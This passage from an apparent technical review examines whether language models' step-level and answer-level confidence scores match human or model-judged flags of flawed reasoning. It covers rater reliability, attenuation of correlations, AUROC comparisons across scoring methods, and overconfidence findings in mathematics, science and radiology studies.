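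The appendix that reports the result gives no rule for combining several people's verdicts into one hit or miss. The score of 0 out of 15 almost certainly doesn't mean that nobody flagged anything, since one Korean-language rater flagged every item and the English-language raters flagged between 48% and 72% of theirs. All 15 items count as unfaithful, so a model that called everything unfaithful would score 15 out of 15. The sample is also so small that, even taken at face value, 0 out of 15 is compatible with a true recognition rate of up to about 22%.

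Shin gives good reason to distrust flags from raters with little training and a vague scale, but the study can't show that people are unable to recognise unsupported reasoning.

### Where raters do worst

Flawed reasoning is probably hardest to flag when it reaches the right answer. As the problems in ProcessBench get harder, such solutions become more common and raters agree less about flawed solutions. This doesn't prove that right answers mislead raters, because the hardest problems are difficult to check whatever the answer, and the agreement figures pool flawed solutions with right and wrong answers. But when a flawed solution reaches the right answer, a rater who knows that answer lacks the warning that a wrong one would give. This could have affected the labels in PRM800K, where the labelling screen showed the correct answer next to the problem.

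Datasets of human flags often underrepresent flawed reasoning that reaches a correct answer. PRM800K favours solutions with wrong answers. Beesetty's raters looked for a dropped detail only in solutions they had judged wrong, and Recchia and colleagues focus on errors serious enough to make the final conclusion wrong. High agreement on such data doesn't show that people would catch a flaw when the final answer is correct.

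Long traces cause a different problem because nobody can label all of them. PRM800K has about 11 labelled steps per solution. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built their reference set from 120 traces averaging about 390 steps, which they considered infeasible to label by hand. Their system tracks what a model has established in a logic, arithmetic or planning puzzle. It flags steps that repeat earlier work, abandon a line that could still succeed, continue after a correct solution or contradict what the model has established.

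Four researchers in natural language processing then read a sample of the flagged steps, along with the steps around each one. They confirmed 110 of 176, or 63%, and couldn't decide on two more. They confirmed 79% of the flags for deriving something that the established results don't permit, but only 32% of those for abandoning a line of reasoning too early. To confirm that a line was abandoned too early, an annotator has to know whether it could still have worked, which is rarely clear from the text. Li and colleagues later showed the annotators the system's own check of the abandoned line for 11 undecided cases. The annotators then decided nine and agreed with the check on seven, though seeing the system's verdict may have swayed them.

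Only one person read each step, so nobody knows how often the annotators would have agreed with one another. Some of the 66 rejected flags may be the annotators' mistakes rather than the system's. The same annotators also read 44 steps that had been picked out as the weakest by token-probability confidence, and confirmed only 5 as wrong. Strictness alone can't easily explain so low a rate, since they accepted most of the flags for impermissible derivations.

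Length can also affect human judgements when long answers are cut off. In Beesetty's study, the humans and the inspector disagreed about the correctness of only four answers, all because of cut-off text. In two cases, the human's copy stopped after about 4,000 characters, before the final answer.

Raters who understand a trace equally well still disagree about inherited errors, as the ten-step example shows. They avoid this disagreement if they stop at the first error, but then any separate mistake later in the trace goes unlabelled. If a confidence score drops at that later mistake, researchers either leave the drop out of the comparison or, if they treat unlabelled steps as sound, count it as a false alarm.

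Sometimes the error is in the question. Two of Beesetty's problems depend on a man's 702 puppies having spots, a detail that the Bengali and Chinese translations left out. The answer key gave 89%, but the correct answer to the translated text was 11%. Across 32 solutions to these versions, the inspector flagged a dropped detail in 27, while the two groups of humans did so in 4 and 8 solutions. Most of these flags recorded a translation fault that the model could not detect, so we would have no reason to expect low confidence at those points.

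### The ceiling that noise sets

Random errors in the flags or the scores lower the correlation between them, and a standard formula gives the size of the effect. Suppose that each observed value is a true value plus a random error:

X = T + e and Y = U + f

Here X might be a step's confidence score and Y a human rating. The reliability of X is the share of its variance that comes from the true values, r_X = var(T) / var(X), and r_Y is the same for Y. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true values, they add to the variance of X and Y but not to their covariance, so cov(X, Y) = cov(T, U). Dividing by the standard deviations of X and Y gives

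observed correlation = true correlation × √(r_X × r_Y)

Beesetty's human raters provide a realistic value for r_Y. When two raters flag about the same share of items, as these did, kappa is almost equal to the correlation between their flags, which estimates the reliability of one rater. Call it 0.66. Suppose a confidence score has a reliability of 0.8, estimated by running the model twice, and a true correlation of 0.7 with the quality that the humans are judging. The observed correlation would be

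0.7 × √(0.8 × 0.66) = 0.51

Even a true correlation of 1 would appear as only 0.73.

Using more raters raises this ceiling. The average of k raters, each with reliability r, has a reliability of kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]. With three raters, reliability would rise from 0.66 to 0.85, and the highest correlation the score could reach would rise from 0.73 to 0.83.

In the human rights study, the law students' agreement on comprehensiveness was only 0.09, so by the same calculation the average of three students' ratings has a reliability of about 0.23. Even perfectly reliable model ratings could then correlate with that average at no more than about 0.48. The judge models' correlations of 0.16 to 0.33 look less poor against that limit, although the limit is a very rough estimate because the students' agreement was so low.

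The formula fails if errors in the human flags are related to errors in the confidence scores. For example, a rater might miss the error in a fluent but wrong step, and the model might also give that step a high confidence score. The observed correlation would then overstate how well the score tracks real flaws. High reliability among raters doesn't rule this out, because they can agree by all missing the same flaw.

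Noise in the flags also limits AUROC, although the correlation formula doesn't apply to it directly. Suppose 10 of 100 steps are flawed, and a rater flags 7 of them and 3 sound steps. A perfect detector that gives every flawed step one low score and every sound step one high score would have an AUROC of 0.83 against that rater's flags.

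## Does low confidence in a step point to the steps that humans flag?

How well low confidence identifies flawed steps depends on how researchers compute it. Scores from a model's own token probabilities, and P(true), usually identify flawed steps little better than guessing, and sometimes worse. Scores that compare a step with correct solutions to the same question do better, but they are not self-reports. Most of this evidence relies on step labels from a second model, because few researchers have collected human flags and confidence scores for the same steps.

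### Nine scores on the same steps

Liu and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, using three fairly small models from 2024 and 2025: Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4-reasoning and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Each model wrote 20 traces per question. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), Math (competition mathematics) and MoreHopQA, where a model has to combine facts from several passages, for example to find the palindromic number closest to the year in which a literary magazine's publisher was founded.

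The models wrote each trace as a list of steps, each with a description, a result and the earlier steps it depended on. GPT-4o then received the question, the correct answer and the steps, and marked each step 1 or 0 without explanation. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the three models for six of the nine scores.

| Score | School mathematics | MoreHopQA | Competition mathematics | Average |
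|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(true) | 0.40–0.53 | 0.51–0.52 | 0.46–0.53 | 0.50 |
| Token probability, length-normalised | 0.37–0.48 | 0.25–0.40 | 0.38–0.51 | 0.39 |
| Entropy | 0.41–0.52 | 0.55–0.61 | 0.51–0.52 | 0.52 |
| LeCo (combines token-probability measures) | 0.29–0.39 | 0.28–0.33 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.35 |
| Consensus, closest matching step | 0.66–0.75 | 0.49–0.67 | 0.52–0.60 | 0.61 |
| Consensus, graph-based | 0.69–0.79 | 0.65–0.81 | 0.58–0.69 | 0.69 |

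The graph-based consensus score had the highest AUROC in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset. Length-normalised token probability had an AUROC below 0.5 in eight of the nine, so it tended to rank wrong steps above correct ones. The pattern was similar on MoreHopQA with a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, where the AUROC was 0.45 for token probability, 0.61 for entropy and 0.80 for the graph-based score.

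Liu and colleagues describe wrong steps as sparse, but their accuracy figures suggest that between a quarter and just over half of the steps were wrong, depending on the model and dataset. A stronger model's traces would contain fewer wrong steps, so at the same AUROC a larger share of the low-scoring steps would be false alarms.

### Why a flawed step can look confident

The P(true) results may reflect how the test was run more than any inability to recognise errors. On competition mathematics, P(true) for Phi-4-reasoning had an expected calibration error of 0.74, and about three quarters of the steps were correct. In all nine combinations, the calibration error is within about two percentage points of the share of correct steps, as it would be if the models gave "true" a probability near 0 for almost every step. Perhaps they put nearly all their probability on other words, such as the opening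 of a longer reply. Kadavath and colleagues' original scores clustered around 50%, so scores near 0 for correct and incorrect steps alike suggest a problem with the prompt or with how the probability was read.

Token probability had an AUROC of 0.25 on the DeepSeek model's MoreHopQA steps. Wrong steps tended to get higher probabilities than correct ones, and it is unclear why. An AUROC of 0.25 is as informative as one of 0.75, because a reader could reverse the ranking.

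Inherited errors are one possible cause. Once a trace contains a wrong result, the steps that build on it may follow so naturally that the model gives them high probabilities. In one test, Liu and colleagues removed every step after the first wrong one in each trace that contained an error. The AUROC of token probability on MoreHopQA rose from 0.40 to 0.49 for Llama and from 0.32 to 0.47 for Phi-4-reasoning, but only from 0.25 to 0.30 for the DeepSeek model. Inherited errors could therefore explain most of the reversal for Llama and Phi-4-reasoning but little of it for the DeepSeek model.

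Entropy did better on first errors. For Phi-4-reasoning it reached 0.68, level with the graph-based score, but it was well below that score for the other two models. A model's own probabilities can therefore help locate the first error in a trace.

Averaging may hide some of this information. Suppose nine of a step's ten tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the tenth, the wrong figure, has 0.30. The geometric mean is 0.88, which is similar to that of a correct step with a few unusual words. The lowest token probability, 0.30, would stand out.

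A token can also have a low probability without being an error. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, give an example from a puzzle about football players who swap positions. Alice is right midfielder and trades places with Claire, but Llama writes that Claire is now "left midfielder". The model gave the wrong word, "left", a probability of 0.77, but gave only 0.25 to "At", the first word of a later sentence, because "After" and "Now" would have worked equally well. A reader who started with the least probable token would look at "At" first.

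### Testing how firmly the model holds to a word

Wen and colleagues address this by adding a little random noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter the model. They then recompute the probability of every token already in the trace to see which ones become less likely. In the football example, noise lowered the probability of "left" from 0.77 to 0.70 and raised that of the correct word, "right", from 0.22 to 0.30. The probability of "At" barely changed.

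The random version repeats this 20 times and scores each token by how much its log-probability varies:

uncertainty of a token = variance of ln p across the noisy runs

The adversarial version makes one deliberate change, shifting all the embeddings slightly in a direction that makes the whole response less likely. Its score is the resulting fall in log-probability:

uncertainty of a token = ln p before the change − ln p after it

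A sentence gets the score of its most uncertain token. These scores measure how sensitive the model's predictions are, so they come from the model but are not self-reports. Computing them requires access to the model's internals, so they can't be computed for most commercial models.

For the main test, Wen and colleagues collected 600 flawed responses from each of three small models, 300 on competition mathematics and 300 on logic puzzles. GPT-5.6 identified the first wrong sentence in every response. Wen and colleagues also tested two newer models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-27B, on 100 flawed responses each to GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The table shows how often the first wrong sentence was among the most uncertain 10% or 20% of sentences.

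| Score | Mathematics and logic, top 10% | Mathematics and logic, top 20% | GPQA, top 10% | GPQA, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, sentence average | 10–20% | 19–39% | 13% | 28–31% |
| Token probability, least likely token | 15–27% | 28–50% | 21–23% | 30–38% |
| Agreement with repeated samples | 15–31% | 21–44% | not tested | not tested |
| Random noise | 28–40% | 46–55% | 26–29% | 42–48% |
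| Adversarial change | 34–45% | 50–59% | 32–36% | 43–50% |

Random guessing would find the first error somewhat more often than 10% or 20% of the time, because the researchers always selected at least one sentence. For example, both settings select one sentence from a six-sentence response, so a random pick has a 17% chance of being right. Average token probability is therefore close to guessing in several of these tests. The adversarial score is clearly better, but its top 10% of sentences still leaves out the first error more than half the time.

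Some errors do not stand out in these scores. In one puzzle, Qwen was told that the tractor was the second oldest vehicle and concluded that it was the second newest. The wrong word scored higher than its neighbours, but several harmless words elsewhere scored higher still. The method also does poorly on factual claims in biographies, with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.68. A method based on repeated sampling reached 0.78 to 0.89 on the same claims, although sampling had done worse on mathematics and logic. The best score to use therefore seems to depend on whether the model has reasoned badly or lacks a fact.

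In Wen and colleagues' study, a human inspector checked GPT-5.6's choice of the first wrong sentence in 180 responses and agreed with 169 of them, or 93.9%. This is far above the agreement among ProcessBench's annotators on flawed solutions. The responses came from small models and may have contained more obvious errors. The inspector also saw GPT-5.6's choice first and then looked for an earlier mistake, which is easier than finding the error unaided and makes agreement more likely. The check supports the labels but doesn't measure how often a person working alone would have flagged the same sentence.

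Low confidence in a correct step may mean that the model was close to a mistake. Wen and colleagues looked at responses in which every step was correct, on questions where repeated attempts often reached different answers. They took the sentences with the most uncertain scores and had the model write each one again ten times, starting just before it. Among the top 10% of sentences by the adversarial score, the riskiest one came out wrong in 19% to 31% of rewrites on average. For the least-likely-token score, the figure was 10% to 22%. A human rater would rightly leave such a sentence unflagged because it is correct as written, so a comparison with human flags counts the low confidence as an error.

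Wen and colleagues also used GPT-5.6 to simulate a person who checks only the most uncertain sentences and sends corrections back to the original model. On a set of precalculus problems, Llama's majority answer was right 43% of the time before any checking. Checking the top 10% of sentences by the adversarial score raised this to 51%, while choosing them by least likely token left it at 43%. Checking the top 20% raised accuracy to 54% with either score. The adversarial score's advantage seems to be largest when there is time to check only a few sentences.

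### What the consensus scores add

Liu and colleagues' graph-based score treats a trace as a network in which results are points and operations are the links between them. For each trace, the method finds the largest part that it has in common with each correct trace. A step's consensus value is

m = correct traces whose common part includes the step / all correct traces

If the common part includes a step for 9 of 12 correct traces, m is 0.75. The researchers then train a small neural network to predict these values from the trace alone, by minimising

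loss = H(p) + λ × CE(p, m)

Here p stands for the network's predicted scores. The cross-entropy CE penalises scores that differ from the consensus values, the entropy H penalises scores near 0.5, and λ sets the balance between them. After training on 2,000 traces, the network can score a new trace without an answer key or further samples.

The "confidence" score is therefore a second model's estimate of how closely a step resembles the steps of correct solutions. The model that wrote the trace contributes only the text. The scores are poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error that ranged from 0.18 to 0.41, although Liu and colleagues call them well calibrated. The entropy term may be the cause, because it pushes scores towards 0 or 1.

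The method needs correct answers for training, and it generally performs worse without them. Treating the majority answer as correct on MoreHopQA lowered AUROC from 0.65 to 0.57 for Llama and from 0.81 to 0.78 for the DeepSeek model, but left it at 0.66 for Phi-4-reasoning. The traces selected by majority vote overlapped with the correct ones by about 80% for Phi-4-reasoning but only 28% for Llama, which had the largest drop. With no selection, AUROC was 0.52 for Llama, 0.65 for the DeepSeek model and 0.55 for Phi-4-reasoning.

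The majority version is the most interesting for judging what a model "knows", because it uses no outside information about which answers are right. For two of the three models, agreement among the model's own attempts ranked steps clearly better than P(true) or token probability did. But that information exists only across many attempts, so a model writing a single trace may not have it.

Liu and colleagues also tried to show that the scores can help models correct wrong answers. They told models that an answer was wrong and asked them to try again, either with no further help or with their earlier trace and its low-scoring steps marked. The success rate was up to 13.5% higher with the marked trace. But that prompt also showed the model its old reasoning and told it to give a different answer, and either could have helped without the scores. A fairer comparison would have used the same prompt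 with steps marked at random.

### Asking for confidence step by step

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) tests self-reports more directly by having the model state its confidence as it writes. After every step, the model gives one percentage for its confidence in that step and another for its confidence that everything so far is correct. The paper compares both with the position of the first invalid step.

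The two percentages correspond to the two ways of flagging the notebook trace. Confidence in the single step should drop at step 4, where rater A placed a flag. Confidence in everything so far should drop there and stay low at step 5, as rater B's flags did. If each step's confidence assumes that the earlier steps are right, the two are linked by

confidence in everything up to step k = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₖ

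If errors are independent, five steps that each have a 95% chance of being correct have a 77% chance of all being correct. Confidence scores that stay at 95% both for each step and for all the steps so far are therefore inconsistent, whether or not the trace contains an error.

In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the model's percentages with very high or very low ones and observed how it continued. According to the paper's full title, models respond to doubt inserted this way but "fail to self-monitor in situ", meaning while they are writing. If so, stated doubt can influence the reasoning that follows, even though models don't reliably express it in the right places.

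Models may do better as judges of finished steps. Zhou and colleagues had 14 models that can read text and images judge another model's steps on 1,200 problems from mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. On average across error types, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated wrong steps 48 percentage points less likely to be correct than correct steps. The gap was 39 points for GPT-4.1 and only 3 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the smallest model. Gemini's gap was 6 points smaller when it judged without writing out its reasoning first. These models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better.

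The averages combine very different results for different kinds of error. GPT-4.1's probability fell by 56 points for numerical mistakes but by only 2 when a step failed to provide a solution. MiniCPM-V-2.6 gave steps that misread the question a probability 22 points higher than correct steps. Low scores from these judges may therefore help find miscalculations but not misunderstandings.

Confidence scores also changed when Zhou and colleagues replaced words with synonyms, rearranged sentences or altered an accompanying image while keeping the meaning the same. GPT-4o's confidence changed by more than one point on 22% of steps and InternVL3-38B's on 62%, but each model's changed by more than 20 points on only about 7%. Some of these changes could be ordinary variation between runs.

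In this benchmark, "confidence" also means confidence in the verdict, rather than the probability that a step is correct. If a model gives a step a 10% chance of being correct, Zhou and colleagues record 90% confidence in the verdict "incorrect". Low confidence therefore marks steps with a probability near 50%, while steps the model rates as very likely wrong get high confidence. The original probability is the better measure to compare with human flags. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing the models' confidence with expert judgements in future work.

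Other researchers collect confidence for each step but test it only against the final answer. Mao, Bisliouk and colleagues (2025), in *Temporalizing Confidence*, used 432 multiple-choice mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam, the Gaokao, and rewrote each one twice to make 1,296. They took step confidence for the model Qwen-7B from its token probabilities, from its own evaluations and from an analysis of how consistent its solution was. They then smoothed each sequence of scores. One method limits how far confidence can recover after a doubtful step:

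new score = the smaller of the original score and (lowest earlier score + a small margin)

With a margin of 0.02, the token-probability score for step 5 of the notebook trace would fall from 0.94 to 0.92, because step 4 scored 0.90.

Mao and colleagues turn the sequence of confidence values into a single score by checking it against a rule. One rule requires confidence to rise above a threshold at some point, and the score is the largest margin by which confidence exceeds that threshold. A single confident step can satisfy this rule even if confidence in every other step is low, so the score can hide the steps that a reader would want to check.

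These scores matched answer correctness much better on average. For self-evaluations, expected calibration error fell from 0.69 when the model gave one overall score to about 0.08 with the best rules. But the scores may have become better calibrated simply by moving towards the model's low accuracy, without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Mao and colleagues report the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Their figures imply that the model was right only about 30% of the time. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.30 would produce a Brier score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, slightly better than the lowest they report, 0.218.

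Scoring each step should help most when flawed reasoning still reaches the right answer. In *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* (2025), this happened in 60 of 879 cases (7%) for an agent working on GSM8K. Most methods caught more of these cases when they scored each step than when they scored the whole response, but step scores were slightly worse at predicting whether the final answer was right. A regression model performed best overall, but it learns from examples, so its success is another case of an outside judge finding flaws rather than a model recognising its own.

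### Where humans supplied the flags

Liu and colleagues came closest to testing whether low confidence points to the steps people flag. For both Phi-4-reasoning and the DeepSeek model, they examined one incorrect trace for each of 50 MoreHopQA questions and checked whether the step with the lowest graph-based score was the one a human had identified as wrong.

| Model | Matches | Match rate | 95% interval |
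|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30 of 50 | 60% | 46–72% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 40 of 50 | 80% | 67–89% |

Liu and colleagues give neither a chance rate nor the lengths of the traces, so their results are hard to judge. The question about the magazine's publisher takes roughly three steps: find the publisher, find its founding year and find the nearest palindrome. If that is typical, guessing would match about a third of the time, and both models did clearly better than that. If most traces had only two steps, the chance rate would be 50%, which is within the interval for Phi-4-reasoning. Always choosing the first or last step might also beat a random guess.

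The model with the higher match rate also had the higher AUROC against GPT-4o's labels, 0.81 compared with 0.66. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the automatic results reflect human judgement. This is some support, but it comes from only one pair of models, and the true difference in match rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 37 percentage points. In describing the check, they also don't report how many people judged the traces or whether the raters had seen the scores, which could easily have drawn them to the lowest-scoring step.

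The check covered only the graph-based score. Nobody tested whether the step with the lowest P(true) or token probability was the one the human had picked, so the match rates of 60% and 80% are not evidence about self-reports.

Liu and colleagues ran a much larger test on 10,000 traces from PRM800K, a dataset with human step labels. The best result was an AUROC of 0.82, the strongest agreement between step scores and human labels in these studies. It came from the simpler consensus score, which uses a step's mean similarity to all the steps in each correct trace. The PRM800K traces were ordinary written solutions, while the main experiments used structured lists.

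However, the same averaging method reached only 0.51 to 0.68 against GPT-4o's labels on the other datasets. The graph-based score, which did best on those datasets, reached 0.66 on PRM800K, probably because free-form text gave it less structure to use. A researcher with no step labels wouldn't know which version to choose. Liu and colleagues couldn't test P(true), entropy or token probability on PRM800K because GPT-4's probabilities weren't available.

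They also report that few of the lowest-scoring steps were false alarms. Among the 20% of steps with the lowest graph-based scores, only 15% to 22% were correct. Some of these figures are hard to reconcile with the main results. On competition mathematics with the DeepSeek model, about 62% of all steps seem to have been correct, as were 63.6% of the highest-scoring four fifths. The share correct in the lowest fifth, x, should then satisfy

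0.62 = 0.8 × 0.636 + 0.2x

which gives 56%, whereas the reported figure is 18.7%. The false-alarm analysis may have used different traces, perhaps only those with wrong answers. For Phi-4-reasoning on school mathematics, the same calculation gives about 20%, reasonably close to the reported 15.4%. The low false-alarm rates are therefore believable in some settings but probably don't apply to all the traces in the main experiment.

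The most direct human evidence on token-probability confidence is still a small check by Li and colleagues, in which annotators confirmed that 5 of the 44 lowest-scoring steps were wrong (11%, with an interval from about 5% to 24%). That is about one error for every nine steps read. The annotators didn't read a comparison set of randomly chosen steps, so it is unclear whether the score beat chance.

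## Does a model's confidence in its answer or its whole reasoning match human ratings of that reasoning?

A score for a whole answer or trace is coarser than a score for each step, but it is closer to how people use confidence. A system that samples several traces often has to act on one, and it may choose the one with the highest score. These scores give some information about reasoning quality, but how much varies by model, and some models reason worse than usual when they are most confident. None of the studies below directly compares a model's confidence with human ratings of whole traces. In most of them, a second model rates the reasoning, and people check at most a sample of its ratings.

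### When the answer is right but the reasoning is flawed

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with 80% confidence, and 80 are right, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated for answers. If the reasoning is flawed for all 20 wrong answers and 16 of the right ones, only 64 answers rest on sound reasoning. Treating 80% as the chance of sound reasoning would overestimate it by 16 percentage points. Because every answer has the same confidence score, the scores also can't be used to identify the 16 right answers with flawed reasoning.

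It is realistic to expect flawed reasoning behind about a fifth of a model's right answers. *Chain-of-Probe* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected answers to multiple-choice school science questions from seven models that are now outdated. GPT-4 read each response and marked its reasoning as flawed if it contained even one error. Between 17% and 27% of the right answers had flawed reasoning, depending on the model. This share wasn't lower for models that answered more questions correctly. LLaMA-2 70B got 84% of the questions right and LLaMA-2 7B only 69%, but the share was about 20% for both.

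Four PhD students also labelled 50 responses and all agreed with one another. GPT-4's verdicts correlated with theirs at 0.88. But the students judged whether the answer and the trace were both correct, so any response with a wrong answer failed automatically. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence of how well GPT-4 detects flawed reasoning behind a right answer, which is the harder task.

Wang and colleagues tracked the models' confidence by interrupting each trace after every sentence, adding the words "So, the answer is (" and recording the token probability of each option letter. They did the same before the reasoning began. This measures confidence in the answer at several points along the trace, not confidence in the sentence just written.

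This difference matters in one of their examples, a question about the numbers of protons, electrons and neutrons in a tin atom. The model writes that dividing the mass number, 119, by the atomic number, 50, gives 50 neutrons. It should have subtracted, and the division is wrong too. Yet its confidence in the correct option, which has 69 neutrons, rises as it writes. In another example, about the phases of the moon, confidence in the final answer drops sharply at a false sentence that mentions only the Earth and the moon. That sentence also supports a different option, "the moon and Earth". Answer confidence seems to fall when a step supports a different answer, whether or not a reader would call the step wrong.

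Drops in confidence are still informative when they happen. Among LLaMA-2 7B traces that contained an error, 26% of the steps were wrong. Confidence fell markedly at 39% of the wrong steps and only 2% of the correct ones, which gives a kappa of about 0.44. That is better than most of the step scores in the previous section, but a reader who relied on the drops would miss about three in five wrong steps.

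Wang and colleagues then trained a decision tree to pick out error-free traces from the highest and lowest confidence in the final answer and the largest fall in that confidence between neighbouring sentences. On average, 88% of the traces it accepted were error-free, compared with about 79% of all traces with right answers. The pattern of confidence therefore seems to provide information about the reasoning beyond whether the answer is right, although the tree also rejected about 30% of the error-free traces. For LLaMA-2 7B, the tree did little better than selecting every trace with a right answer, at 81% against 80%.

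The tree accepted 109 flawed LLaMA-2 7B responses. In 90% of them, the model favoured the same option from before the first sentence through to the last, a pattern researchers call early answering. On a broad set of exam questions, four models did this in 43% to 52% of cases, and they were right more often when they did, probably because the questions were easier. High confidence may be reasonable in such cases, since the model can already pick the right option without reasoning, but it is confidence in the answer and not in the explanation that follows.

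Sampling consistency has the same weakness. In *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B answer graduate-level science questions many times and measured confidence in each answer by how many samples shared it. OpenAI's o4-mini judged whether the reasoning was correct. Among the outputs with the highest answer confidence, the reasoning was correct clearly less often than the answer.

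The gap matters because some developers train models on their own most consistent answers, which rewards the reasoning behind those answers, whether or not it is sound. Jang and colleagues give the example of a question about the temperature of water whose molecules form a rigid lattice. In one reasoning trace, the model wrongly treats 32°C, 100°C and 212°C all as boiling points and so picks 0°C, the right answer. A model trained to prefer that trace might later say that water boils at 32°C.

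They also ranked the outputs by P(true). To compute it, they asked Llama whether its reasoning was correct, then whether its answer was, and multiplied the two probabilities. The outputs with the highest P(true) had sound reasoning more often than those with the highest answer confidence. This looks more promising than the near-chance results for P(true) on single steps, some of which came from the same Llama model. But the ranking mixed outputs from different questions, so a high P(true) may only have reflected an easy question.

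Comparing outputs for the same question gives some support to that explanation. When Jang and colleagues used P(true) to choose among eight outputs per question, Llama's accuracy was 89.7% on school mathematics and 25.2% on hard competition mathematics. Choosing the most common answer instead gave 89.6% and 25.6%. These figures measure only whether the answers were correct, so P(true) may still have chosen outputs with better reasoning.

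### Does reasoning for longer, or looking again, help?

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, asked four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025 to answer questions and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. They compared this confidence with whether the answer was correct, but nobody rated the reasoning. The models often gave confidences above 85% for wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, every model was right less than 40% of the time.

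Mei and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning for two of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. The effect on calibration depended on whether the extra reasoning helped. On graduate-level science questions, going from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered expected calibration error by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy hardly improved and calibration got worse. Averaged over all the datasets, both accuracy and calibration improved, although they summarize their results as showing that models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning.

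The stronger evidence for growing overconfidence comes from questions that the models got wrong at every setting. Because all these answers are wrong, expected calibration error equals average confidence. With extra reasoning, it rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Mei and colleagues compare this with an experiment in which people given more time to think became more confident even when their answers stayed the same.

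The paper then tested whether a model can do better by examining its own trace. A new session of the model received the question, trace and answer, and gave a fresh confidence score. One prompt asked it to think about the trace. Another told it to identify the flaws, and the strictest version also removed the original confidence score. In one example, a model dated an art commission to 1961 with 75% confidence, but the correct year was 1969. On a second look, it called its reasoning "inexact biographical guesses" and lowered its confidence to 20%.

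Averaged over Claude, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, calibration got slightly worse with the neutral prompt and improved with the two critical prompts. However, only o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 improved. Claude became more overconfident, and the share of its scores between 90% and 95% nearly doubled.

Even the improvement is weak evidence that the models found real flaws. An instruction to identify the flaws implies that there are some, so a model may lower its confidence in every answer. This improves calibration when a model is overconfident and usually wrong, as on SimpleQA. It should worsen calibration when the model is usually right, and the strictest prompt did so slightly on StrategyQA, an easier dataset. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need AUROC before and after the second look, or flaws flagged by humans to compare with those the models listed. Also, when a model's internal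 reasoning was hidden, Mei and colleagues had it examine a trace written in its visible response, which may differ from the hidden reasoning.

Overconfidence has more serious consequences in medicine. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 on simulated patients' questions about 200 radiology reports. The models had to write a rationale, then an answer and a confidence score from 1 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the 12,000 answers, but not the rationales, from 1 (inaccurate or a clinically significant error) to 3 (accurate and comprehensive).

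The models gave 131 answers that contained clinically significant misinformation. GPT-4o mini gave a confidence score of 8 or more to 94% of its errors, Grok to all of its errors and Claude to 62%. Accepting every answer with a score of at least 8 would therefore have let most of these errors through. Claude's lower figure could mean that it tended to give lower scores to its errors than to its good answers, or that it gave lower scores overall. The percentages can't settle this because they don't include how often each model gave high scores to its good answers.

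Three radiologists independently rated 1,200 of the answers, and a panel of four settled the disagreements. Gemini's ratings matched the final ones 90.5% of the time. But about 91% of all the answers got the top rating of 3, so giving every answer a 3 would probably have matched about as often. The panel also read Gemini's reasons before settling the disagreements, which may have moved the final ratings towards Gemini's. The radiologists' own judgements matter here because, unlike the answer keys in the other studies, they take account of how harmful an error could be.

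### Are the most confident traces the best reasoned?

If confidence tracked reasoning quality, a model's most confident traces would be its best reasoned. *Filtered Reasoning Score* tests this on nine small open models and six datasets of mathematics, science and common-sense questions. Each model wrote 16 traces per question. The researchers measured confidence in each trace from the probabilities of its least probable tenth of tokens. They then ranked all of a model's traces on each dataset by confidence and sampled from the top.

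GPT-4o-mini then rated the traces from 1 to 5 on four criteria, with the correct answer in front of it. The criteria were internal consistency (which the paper calls faithfulness), flow, factual accuracy, and whether every step was useful and correctly calculated. So a different model judged the reasoning, while the confidence came from the model that wrote it. The ratings become a score through

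score = average over the four criteria of (rating − 1) / 4

which the paper multiplies by 100. The table compares randomly chosen traces with the most confident tenth.

| Model | Quality, random traces | Quality, most confident tenth | Right answers, most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 77.1 | 88.5 | 77.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 63.1 | 79.9 | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 71.9 | 76.3 | 68.0% |
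| Phi-4 | 75.0 | 74.2 | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 74.4 | 73.8 | 49.8% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 77.4 | 69.7 | 79.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.2 | 68.1 | 64.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.8 | 63.1 | 64.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 41.7 | 26.3 | 15.1% |

High-confidence traces had better reasoning for three models, worse reasoning for three others, and almost the same quality of reasoning for the remaining three. The 7B DeepSeek model and Phi-4-reasoning had nearly the same reasoning quality on random traces, but differed by almost 19 points on their most confident ones. Their most confident answers were right about equally often, so checking answers alone would not have shown this difference.

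Phi-4-reasoning's score is low because many of its most confident traces solve the problem correctly and then repeat sentences such as "I'll produce final answer" for thousands of characters. Repeated text is easy to predict, so confidence goes up. In one example, the model works out that someone who reads a 249-page book in three days reads 83 pages a day, then repeats itself for about 8,600 characters. GPT-4o-mini gave this trace 5 for factual accuracy, 2 for consistency and 1 for each of the other criteria, for a score of 31 out of 100.

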